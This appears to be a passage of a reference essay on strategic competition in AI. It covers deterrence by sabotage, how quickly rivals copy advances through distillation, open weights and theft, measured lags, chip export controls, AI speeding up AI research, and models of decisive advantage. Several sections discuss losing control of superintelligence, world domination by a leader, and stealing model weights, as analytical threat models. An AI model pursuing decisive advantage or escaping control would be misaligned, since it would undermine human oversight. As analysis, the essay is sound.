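The threat of such attacks might stop a leader from pulling too far ahead, even if nobody carries them out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that has deterred nuclear war. They argue that the first state to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) could dominate its rivals, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. In their view, rivals will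 accept neither outcome, so they will sabotage the project before it nears completion. Since every state can foresee this, none should attempt to win outright.

They arrange the possible attacks by how openly hostile they are:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages, hacking its scientists' phones |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting training data or weights, making chips fail more often |
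| Open cyberattack | Disabling cooling or power, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI |

Defence is much harder, they argue. No data centre above ground can currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Burying one could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Burial would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees, and rivals could attack during construction. The follower needs no comparable AI for any of these attacks, so if the argument is right, it can counter even a very general lead.

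When the threat is credible depends on what the follower would lose by waiting. Let *p* be the chance that the leader's project will give it a decisive advantage, *D* the harm this would do to the follower, *q* the chance that sabotage would prevent it, and *C* the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile when

*p* × *q* × *D* > *C*

Suppose that *D* = 100, *C* = 10 and *q* = 0.5. If *p* is 5 percent, the left side is 2.5 and the follower should wait. If *p* is 60 percent, it is 30 and the follower should attack. Pruet and colleagues also conclude that the side that is behind has little reason to attack if AI improves gradually, but a strong reason if a small lead can suddenly become decisive. A leader whose advantage grew steadily might therefore never provoke an attack, even if the gap eventually became very large.

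The follower also has to know what the leader is doing. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI could make important discoveries inside a data centre that outsiders can barely observe. From a satellite, a data centre training a dangerous model may look the same as one serving customers. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site complies with agreed limits. The leader would have to let the inspectors in, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give it a reason to do so.

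Covert sabotage is also hard to use as a deterrent. By Green and Long's tests, a state should hide a capability if an opponent could counter it and the state could not replace it. A hidden capability can still win a war, but it cannot deter an opponent who doesn't know about it.

Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge. They also say that one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging program, is enough to spy on most AI companies. If a state demonstrated such a flaw to prove its readiness, Apple or Slack would soon patch it. The state could instead announce that it had several flaws without naming them, but the leading state might not believe it, or might use its own models to find them first. Missiles don't have this problem, because the leading state can know about them and still be unable to stop them. But using them could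 start a war.

Leaders face the same choice about their own advantages. A government can reveal its data centres and the general ability of its models, because a rival can't cancel these just by knowing about them. It has much more reason to hide which of the rival's networks its models have entered.

Finally, sabotage may only delay the leader. Suppose the leader is a year ahead and an attack destroys six months of training. The lead falls to six months, but the leader still has its researchers and methods, and knows what to guard against next time. If it retaliates and sets the follower back six months as well, it is a year ahead again. To hold the leader back, the follower would have to keep attacking or use the delay to catch up. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and intend it to allow time for inspection and agreement, which is a more modest aim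 than cancelling a lead.

### Adaptation on both sides

In *From Bletchley Park to the AI Age*, the defence analyst Robbin Laird (2026) describes wartime codebreaking as "co-evolution", in which each German change forced the Allies to adapt and each Allied success risked provoking another change. He expects the same pattern in AI, where opponents will look for weaknesses in models, attack their data and overload automated sensors, and the owners will have to keep adjusting. He therefore considers it a mistake to treat any present lead as stable, or to expect a single model to decide a war.

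The drones in Ukraine fit this description better than Bletchley Park does. The Allies adapted to one German change after another, but many of those changes were routine. If the German command had known of the Allies' success, it would have replaced Enigma altogether. Laird himself mentions the Germans' faith in their ciphers, which is hard to reconcile with his continuous "feedback loop".

The difference probably lies in what each side could see. When a drone hits its target despite jamming, the defender knows at once that something has changed, but when a convoy turned away from a line of U-boats, the Germans could put it down to luck. A leader that uses AI in visible weapons should therefore expect countermeasures within months, while one that uses it to read messages or plan operations may face none for years.

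Laird's pattern also applies only where an opponent can respond. It describes electronic warfare, intelligence and hacking well, and these matter a great deal in war. It applies much less to AI that discovers materials, runs factories or helps train its successor, because a follower cannot stop that work by changing its own behaviour.

One side can stay ahead even when both keep adapting. By late 1943 the Allies were generally solving Shark within a day, despite all the German changes. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes resilience central to national AI strategy for a related reason: a country that falls behind early can still do better over a longer contest. Laird goes further, predicting that no side will keep a monopoly on today's AI advantages for long. Bletchley Park is poor evidence for that prediction, because Germany never copied the bombe, though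 it repeatedly took away the Allies' access to its messages.

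## How quickly do rivals reproduce advances in AI?

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a model that worked through hard problems step by step, as OpenAI's o1 had done since the previous September. OpenAI's researchers still knew how to build a successor and its customers could still use o1, but anyone could now get much the same ability elsewhere. Hut 8, by contrast, lost its access to the Atlantic U-boats' messages when the German navy introduced Shark.

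When rivals copy a leader's ability, how much the leader loses depends largely on how long it had the ability to itself. Rivals can shorten that time by reading what the leader publishes, hiring its staff, downloading its models, training on their outputs, stealing their weights, or making the same discovery on their own.

### Making the same discovery

The British discovery of public-key cryptography began in 1970, when James Ellis of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that grew out of Bletchley Park, argued that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Nobody at GCHQ found a practical method until 1973, when Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined, devised what was essentially RSA in an evening. In 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two strangers to agree on a secret number over an open line.

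Williamson's idea fits in a few lines. Everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. Anna secretly picks 6, divides 5⁶ by 23 and sends Ben the remainder, 8. Ben secretly picks 15, divides 5¹⁵ by 23 and sends Anna the remainder, 19. Anna then divides 19⁶ by 23, Ben divides 8¹⁵ by 23, and both get a remainder of 2, a shared number that neither has sent. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, there is no publicly known practical way for an eavesdropper to find the shared number with an ordinary computer.

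GCHQ kept both methods secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published Williamson's method in the United States in 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the other, RSA, in 1977. GCHQ had kept Williamson's method to itself for about two years and RSA for about four. It had made little use of them, and it did not reveal until 1997 that it had come first.

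Cocks knew from Ellis's argument that a solution was worth looking for. A company that releases a new kind of model gives all its rivals the same encouragement. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI progress, compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners seriously attempted after someone had achieved it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. GCHQ gave outsiders no such hint, which may be one reason its lead lasted years.

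### Papers, people and weights

AI companies and universities have published many of the field's most important ideas, including the transformer, the design behind modern language models. But publication also helps the leader. If a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower and a published technique doubles what each can do with its compute, the leader is still ten times ahead. Epoch AI points out that leading companies also read their rivals' papers and can study their open-weight models.

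Researchers who change companies take with them knowledge that papers leave out. Some have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral in France, but others move the other way, often for money. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. But Chinese companies do not seem to depend on hiring from American ones. Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain who researches AI, notes in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that nearly all of R1's roughly 200 authors had studied at Chinese universities, and almost half had studied only in China.

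Once a model's weights are public, rivals can use the model without reproducing it. Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, and within weeks outsiders had made versions that followed instructions, handled images or ran on smaller computers. The weights do not reveal the training data or the experiments that failed, so rivals who have them may still not know how to make a better model.

The same is true of stolen weights. A model with three trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills three terabytes. Copying it would take less than seven hours over a one-gigabit connection, or four minutes over a fast link inside a data centre. The thief would also need enough chips to run it. Like the lists of Enigma keys that Britain captured in 1941, a stolen model saves its new owner a lot of work for a time. Unlike the keys, which expired on a fixed date, the model keeps working and only falls behind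 newer ones.

### Distillation

Rivals can learn from the answers an AI company sells, even if the company protects its model's weights. In distillation, developers put questions to a strong "teacher" model, keep the good answers and train a "student" model to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a report on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. They paid for each answer once and could reuse it without paying again.

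How much of the teacher's ability the student acquires depends on the subject and the student's size. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9 percent on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97.3. On a four-choice test of graduate-level science, where guessing would score 25 percent, it scored 33.8 and R1 scored 71.5. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 on the science test. Small models can apparently learn a method of solving problems much more easily than a large body of knowledge.

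Epoch AI estimates that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several times over, though probably not tenfold. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai), combined. A follower that uses distillation still has to train its model on problems by trial and error, which takes a lot of compute.

People disagree about how much distillation explains China's progress. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Anthropic's Fable to build its model Kimi K3, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up as far as they had. Two people familiar with Chinese developers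 disagreed and credited better engineering, algorithms and data. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, K3 is too good for distillation to have contributed much.

American companies' efforts to stop distillation provide a rough test of how much followers depend on it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that better safeguards helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. But Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October, after the safeguards had tightened. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, treats this as proof that Chinese models do not owe everything to distillation. This seems right, though Moonshot could have collected answers before the safeguards tightened and used them later. The two cases suggest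 that distillation saves followers time, and that at least one follower can make progress with less of it.

### DeepSeek R1 and its successors

DeepSeek's R1 shows how quickly a follower can work out a method the leader has kept secret. OpenAI had announced that o1 learned to reason by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, but had not published the details. DeepSeek found a simple version that worked. Its model attempts the same problem several times, and a program checks only the final answers, so nobody has to mark the reasoning. Training then makes the better-than-average attempts more likely. If one attempt in four is right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25. The right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below, and training adjusts the model in proportion.

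Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many. DeepSeek published its method and weights, so other developers could reproduce R1 much more easily than DeepSeek had reproduced o1. Several Chinese companies then released their own open-weight models.

*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that compares models on 17 benchmarks, found that open models were closest to the leaders around the time of R1 and had since fallen further behind. In July 2026 Moonshot's K3 came close to the leaders again. Interconnects describes R1 as a quick switch to a new kind of model, and K3 as the result of doing known things well on a larger scale. K3's approach depends more on having enough chips.

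### How many months behind?

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking a follower's score today and finding when the leader first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. By this measure, R1 was 130 days behind at its release, K3 was 95 days behind and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the beginning of September. By 3 December no open-weight model had beaten K3.1 Pro, so the lag had grown to 93 days, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368.

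Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months, based on the lag on each day from January to late May 2026. It compares models on its own index, which combines many benchmarks. To allow for error, it repeatedly resamples the benchmark results and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the samples. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the average lag rises to six months.

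Two government bodies tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports the results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats open-weight models' lag behind the frontier as time for defenders to prepare before hackers get the same abilities without safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated GLM-5.2 about equal overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

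| Measure | Lag |
|---|---|
| Raschka, Progress Index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, hacking tests, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, general tests, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

All these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, about three months further behind than Moonshot's. Epoch AI separately found that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

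The lag also varies by subject. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts this with K3's release ten weeks later as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But K3 rivalled the leaders on key benchmarks in general. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* still put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cyber abilities, so Amodei's estimate was not far off.

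### Why the months can mislead

Developers can tune a model to do well on a public benchmark, since they can see the questions. The LessWrong comparison found open models eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks and four to six months behind on public ones. The leaders may also have better unreleased models. A company that tests a model internally for three months before releasing it is three months further ahead than its release date suggests, unless its rivals do the same.

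A lag in months is also a poor guide to how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this forward-looking gap from the usual backward-looking one. Suppose the leader scores 110 in July and jumps to 140 in December, when the follower reaches 110. The backward-looking gap is five months, but if the follower gains ten points every six months, it will need another 18 months to reach 140. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, the same as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already had 60.

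The figures can exaggerate the gap too. Moonshot was selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 12 days before it published the weights, so for paying users Raschka's 64-day gap was 52 days. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only one model was ahead of it that week on another Artificial Analysis index, by 58 points to 55. Many users don't need the best model, and they may lose nothing by using a follower's model for a task that both can do. AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost about $85 with an older Claude model and $46 with GLM-5.2, which performed equally well.

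A shrinking lag also doesn't have to keep shrinking. Dborin's *Prediction* extended the trend and forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

### Do ideas spread too fast to hoard?

Lags of a few months lead Dotterrer to the strong conclusion that no country can keep an AI breakthrough to itself. In his 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, he argues that ideas cross borders too quickly, through papers, open models and people, and that the advantage goes to whoever has the compute and skilled staff to use an idea first. He contrasts AI, whose chips are on sale around the world, with nuclear weapons. The physics of the bomb has been in textbooks for decades, but only nine countries have built one, because the materials are scarce and governments can control them.

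Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli reached nearly the opposite conclusion about weapons in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). Before the First World War, Germany quickly built battleships to rival Britain's *Dreadnought*. China has had much more trouble matching American stealth fighters, despite the internet, global trade and extensive cyber espionage. Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. A modern fighter has thousands of interacting parts, and much of the knowledge needed to make them work together exists only in the experience of the organisations that have done it, so a rival cannot get it by stealing the drawings.

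The main question is whether an AI model is more like a textbook idea or a stealth fighter. A copied file of weights works exactly as well as the original, whereas every copy of a fighter needs a factory that can build it. The short lags also count against Gilli and Gilli's argument, if it is applied directly to models. But their argument fits chips very well, because China knows in general how advanced chips work and still cannot make enough good ones. Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounted for most of the difference in performance among the most capable models.

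Dotterrer agrees with them more than his talk of ideas suggests. He considers the engineering that adapts a model to a military task "tacit, contextual, and organization-specific", and expects it to spread much more slowly than algorithms. If he is right, a leader can keep an advantage in using AI even while rivals copy its models. His claim that chips are hard to control is less convincing, because the controls became much stricter after he wrote.

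### Chips and models that followers cannot get

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has reversed some restrictions, and many chips have arrived without approval. In December 2025 the White House allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. That is some 750,000 chips if each uses about two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment.

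Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. In his July accusation, Kratsios said that Moonshot had used barred Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this. Overseas data centres now need a licence to supply large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips to companies headquartered in China.

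Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited by The Business Times. Suppose each new model is two months behind the frontier when it appears, as K3.1 Pro was, and the lag then grows by a day every day until the next release. With six months between releases, Moonshot would be two to eight months behind, or five on average. With a year between them, it would be two to 14 months behind, or eight on average. The real effect could be larger, since a model trained with less compute might also start further behind, but another Chinese company might release something better in the meantime.

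The shortage affects existing services too. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reports that in November DeepSeek began cutting off long conversations and limiting daily use for people who don't pay. Developers can partly compensate by using their chips better. Z.ai says its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 matches models three or four times as large. In April, before the new rule, Epoch AI thought the gap between China and the United States was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. It was much less sure about the longer run. China has more than twice the electricity-generating capacity of the United States, so electricity may not limit it once it has the chips.

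Even a follower with plenty of chips needs time. In an example from Epoch AI, a company learns exactly how a rival's new model works on the day it is released. If the company takes three months to train its own version, the leader has three more months to improve. Followers also have to find out which methods work, and MiniMax and Zhipu still spend more compute on experiments than on their final training runs.

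The leader can slow rivals further by not selling its best models. Outsiders then can't distil them, and rivals may not know what is worth trying to reproduce. The company can still use these models itself, including for research on the next one. But customers pay for much of the compute that keeps the leader ahead, and they may go elsewhere if it withholds too much for too long.

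## Can a lead in AI grow faster than rivals can close it?

A follower can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability widens. If the leader's models gain ten points a year on some test, a follower six months behind is five points behind. If the leader doubles its pace and the follower does the same six months later, the gap grows to ten points, though the lag is still six months. A follower that can't match the faster pace falls further behind in months too.

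A lead in AI could help a company get further ahead. Better AI can do more of the research that produces the next model. A company with many users also gains data and experience that help it improve its models, and revenue to buy more chips. Similarly, the messages Hut 8 decrypted gave it cribs for decrypting more, until the German navy changed a codebook. But a follower in AI can't interrupt the leader's research by changing its own systems.

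### Decisive strategic advantage

The best-known version of this idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom described a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to "achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sytsma, 2026, *Decisive Economic Advantage*).

A short lead could become decisive if progress suddenly sped up. Suppose two projects each double their AI's ability every year, and one is six months ahead, so its AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the other's (2^0.5). Then the leader's AI becomes good enough to do research by itself, and its doubling time drops from a year to a month. By the time the follower reaches the same point six months later, the leader's AI has doubled in ability six times and is 64 times as capable as the follower's.

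The result depends heavily on how abrupt the change is. If the doubling time fell only from 12 months to nine, the leader would be about 1.6 times as capable as the follower when the follower reached that point, which is hardly more than before. Sceptics also doubt that the leader would be the only one moving at the faster pace for long, since rivals have usually copied or bought new technologies.

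### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Between August and October 2026, a team from METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of AI models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team examined internal test results, compute and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and the team tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

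The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Many of the tasks had clear answers, so the finding may not apply to messier work. Outsiders also can't check the best evidence, because Anthropic removed most of it from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks it knows useful things that its rivals don't.

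To double overall progress, AI must speed up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Progress comes partly from better software and partly from more compute. If each normally contributes half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total (½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2). Software research itself needs both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple formula in which the two matter equally:

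research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

With no extra compute, tripling the output takes nine times the labour. Cotra also allows for new ideas becoming harder to find, and very tentatively estimates that AI has multiplied researchers' labour about tenfold. Anthropic's employees informally estimate that it has done so about twelvefold.

METR's report changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, their boldest model had put the chance of such a large acceleration by November 2026 below 4 percent. They now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that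 AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their methods give different dates for the automated researcher. Extending employees' estimates of their own speed-up gives mid-2028, while the group's main model, restricted to runs that match METR's figures, gives February 2027. METR's report was the largest single influence on these forecasts, so they are not separate evidence that the report is right.

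A faster pace at one company also doesn't prove that its lead is growing. If AI doubled the leader's pace and raised the follower's by only 50%, the lead would grow each year by what used to be six months' progress. If AI doubled both at the same moment, the gap in ability would stay the same, and the follower would be half as many months behind. METR studied only Anthropic, so its estimate doesn't show which of these is happening.

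### RAND's model of two economies

Sytsma, a researcher at RAND, asks when a lead in AI would turn into lasting economic dominance. His model has two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, and AI that can do any work a person can. It tracks the gaps between the blocs in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have to run it.

Let *x* be the gap in quality and *z* the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means equality. Once the leader's initial head start has ended, and if both blocs have enough hardware:

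yearly change in *x* = *ax* + *βz*

yearly change in *z* = *ρx* + *bz*

The number *β* measures how much a bloc learns from using AI, and *ρ* measures how much an improvement in AI increases its use. A negative *a* or *b* means that imitation and catching up tend to close the gap. Suppose *a* and *b* are both −0.2 and both gaps are now 1. If *β* and *ρ* are 0.1, each gap is shrinking at a rate of 0.1 a year. If *β* and *ρ* are 0.9, each gap is growing at 0.7 a year, even though imitation is just as strong. In general, when *a* and *b* are negative, the gaps grow if *βρ* is greater than *ab*. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel.

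A shortage of hardware limits how much AI a bloc can use, which at first holds the leader back. But a richer leader can buy more hardware, learn more from using it, improve its AI and become richer still. If it can expand faster than the follower, the shortage eventually protects its lead.

The most powerful mechanism is AI that improves itself, which the model represents by a positive *a*. If *a* is 0.5, the quality gap doubles about every 1.4 years, even without the other loops. The gap is measured on a logarithmic scale, so doubling it squares the ratio of the leader's quality to the follower's. AI that starts twice as good as the follower's becomes 4 times as good, then 16, then 256, in a little over four years.

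### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 combinations of parameters, 500 for each of eight scenarios. The scenarios differed in the length of the head start, from three months to two years, and in how quickly investment responded to higher productivity. He counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If they started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio in 20 years.

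Between about 40 and 60 percent of runs reached that threshold, depending on the scenario.

| Main mechanism | Runs that reached a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|
| Self-improving AI | 1,942 |
| Income reinvested in hardware | 80 |
| Development flywheel alone | 2 |

In a shorter article with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to reach the threshold at about ten years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it. A longer head start made the 100-fold gap more common but had much less effect on whether the gap would eventually close. In every scenario, the model tended back towards equality in about 20 percent of runs.

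These percentages depend strongly on the parameter ranges Sytsma chose. He let *a* take any value between −0.3 and 0.5 with equal probability, so he assumed self-improving AI from the start in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. About 78 percent of those reached the threshold, compared with about 5 percent of the other 1,500. The model is therefore better evidence of what self-improvement would do than of how likely dominance is.

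The upper limit of 0.5 comes from this calculation:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 = 0.53

Here 1.4 is the current yearly growth of AI software on a logarithmic scale, and Sytsma assumes that automated research would make it four times as fast. He also assumes that half of this progress matters for the quality of AI and that a quarter of the gain stays with the leader instead of spreading to the follower. The last assumption concerns the point in dispute. The result is also a steady difference in growth rates, but the model uses it as *a*, which multiplies a growing gap. The model therefore turns a steady advantage into an accelerating one.

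### Stopping the leader at a fivefold gap

Sytsma then took the runs that had reached a 100-fold gap and let the follower intervene when the leader's income was five times the follower's. The more effective policy, "full-stack denial", slowed the leader's research and restricted its supply of hardware.

| Strength of the policy | Dominance averted without self-improving AI | Dominance averted with self-improving AI |
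|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 3% |
| Medium | 68% | 6% |
| Strong | 93% | 12% |

Without self-improvement, the leader depends on hardware and on learning from use, and the policy weakens both. With self-improvement, even the strong form of the policy usually only delays dominance, by an average of little more than a year, though it averts dominance in about a quarter of these cases if the follower begins soon enough. A milder policy, which limits the leader's sales in other countries and what it learns from them, averts dominance in at most 19 percent of cases without self-improvement and at most 1 percent with it.

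Full-stack denial is much harder than introducing a new cipher, because the follower has to restrict what the leader can buy and build. In the real contest over chips, the leader has been restricting the follower instead. A follower that doesn't control the leader's suppliers could not count on the 93 percent.

Sytsma presents the results as a study of how such a competition might work, not a forecast. The model measures income and does not show whether the richer bloc could defeat or coerce the poorer one, which might still have nuclear weapons. It includes no allies or third countries. It assumes that developers can deploy their AI reliably and keep control of it, and that the strength of imitation stays the same however far behind the follower is. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, some gaps that grow without limit in the model would instead settle at a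 very large size.

### What growth adds to a secret that may not survive

How much growth is worth depends on how likely the advantage is to survive. Axelrod and Iliev's formula for the value of a secret can illustrate this, with an extension that is this reference's own and not part of their model. Suppose the owner uses an asset every year and it survives each year with probability *S*, its Stealth. It yields 3.5 in the first year, and the yield grows at a rate *g* for as long as the asset survives. With *w* again the discount rate, the total value is

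*V* = 3.5 / (1 − *w*(1 + *g*)*S*)

With *w* = 0.9:

| Stealth | Value without growth | Value with 10 percent growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| 0.8 | 12.5 | 16.8 |

Growth of 10 percent raises the asset's value by about a third when the asset has an 80 percent chance of surviving each year. When that chance is 40 percent, the same growth raises the value by only 6 percent, because the owner usually loses the asset before it has grown much.

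If the yield grows fast enough, the expected total has no limit. At a Stealth of 0.8, the yield would have to grow by about 39 percent a year, but at 0.4 it would have to nearly triple every year. The formula treats survival as all or nothing, as when a new codebook ends access to a cipher. A lead in AI is more likely to erode gradually, and part of its value can outlast the lead because the owner keeps its models.

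### What could keep followers close

If AI speeds up research, a follower can use the leader's AI for its own research. Suppose the leader uses its first model to develop a second, uses the second to develop a third, and then sells access to the third. A follower that uses the third model to develop a fourth avoids paying to develop the first two. It could even overtake the leader after spending far less on research.

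The leader can withhold its best model and sell a weaker or more specialised one. It can also limit how much outsiders use the model, which matters if automated research requires running it on a very large scale. Withholding the model for six months would leave followers with tools six months older than the leader's, and that handicap is greater when AI is improving faster.

Secrecy of this kind only works if the leader can prevent theft. Lifland and colleagues expect that if American companies train an automated researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model's weights. A thief gains more from a single copy as AI gets better at research, because a stolen automated researcher, unlike an ordinary model, could help develop its own replacement.

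The thief or the customer would still need compute. Under Cotra's formula, a follower with as much AI labour as the leader but a quarter of its experiment compute would produce half as much research (√¼ = ½). Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times an adversary's AI compute could make scientific discoveries decisively faster. For AI research, Cotra's formula suggests that the answer depends on whether humans or AI do the work. If both sides have the same number of human researchers, ten times the experiment compute gives only about 3.2 times the output (√10). But when AI does the research, the chips also supply the labour. If both sides split their chips between labour and experiments in the same way, the leader has ten times as much of each and produces ten times as much research (√(10 × 10)).

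Limits on compute therefore slow the leader's acceleration, but can also prevent a follower with fewer chips from catching up. As AI takes over more of the research, differences in compute matter more.

Diminishing returns give followers a better chance of catching up. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and the first took 12 months to develop. If each model also takes 1.3 times as much work as the last, the next two take about 10.4 and 9 months, and progress accelerates. If each takes 1.8 times as much work, they take about 14.4 and 17.3 months, and progress slows even though AI keeps getting better at research. The leader then has to solve each harder problem first, while followers can study a solution that already works.

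*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic's acceleration is recent, and a year of fast progress is too short to show how much harder the next ideas will be to find.

### Slowing down on purpose

A leader may also choose to give up part of its lead. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In November he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks so that it could improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He called this a very substantial delay, since American companies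 are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

The delay may set Anthropic back by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep working with existing models and running smaller experiments during the delay.

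A waiting period interferes more directly with self-improvement. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates the median delays if developers applied such a rule throughout the period of rapid progress:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
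|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Developers have to wait again after each improvement, so the total delay can be longer than a single waiting period. The companies' order might not change if they all waited, but a leader that waited alone could lose most of a six-month lead to a delay of 3.5 to 5 months.

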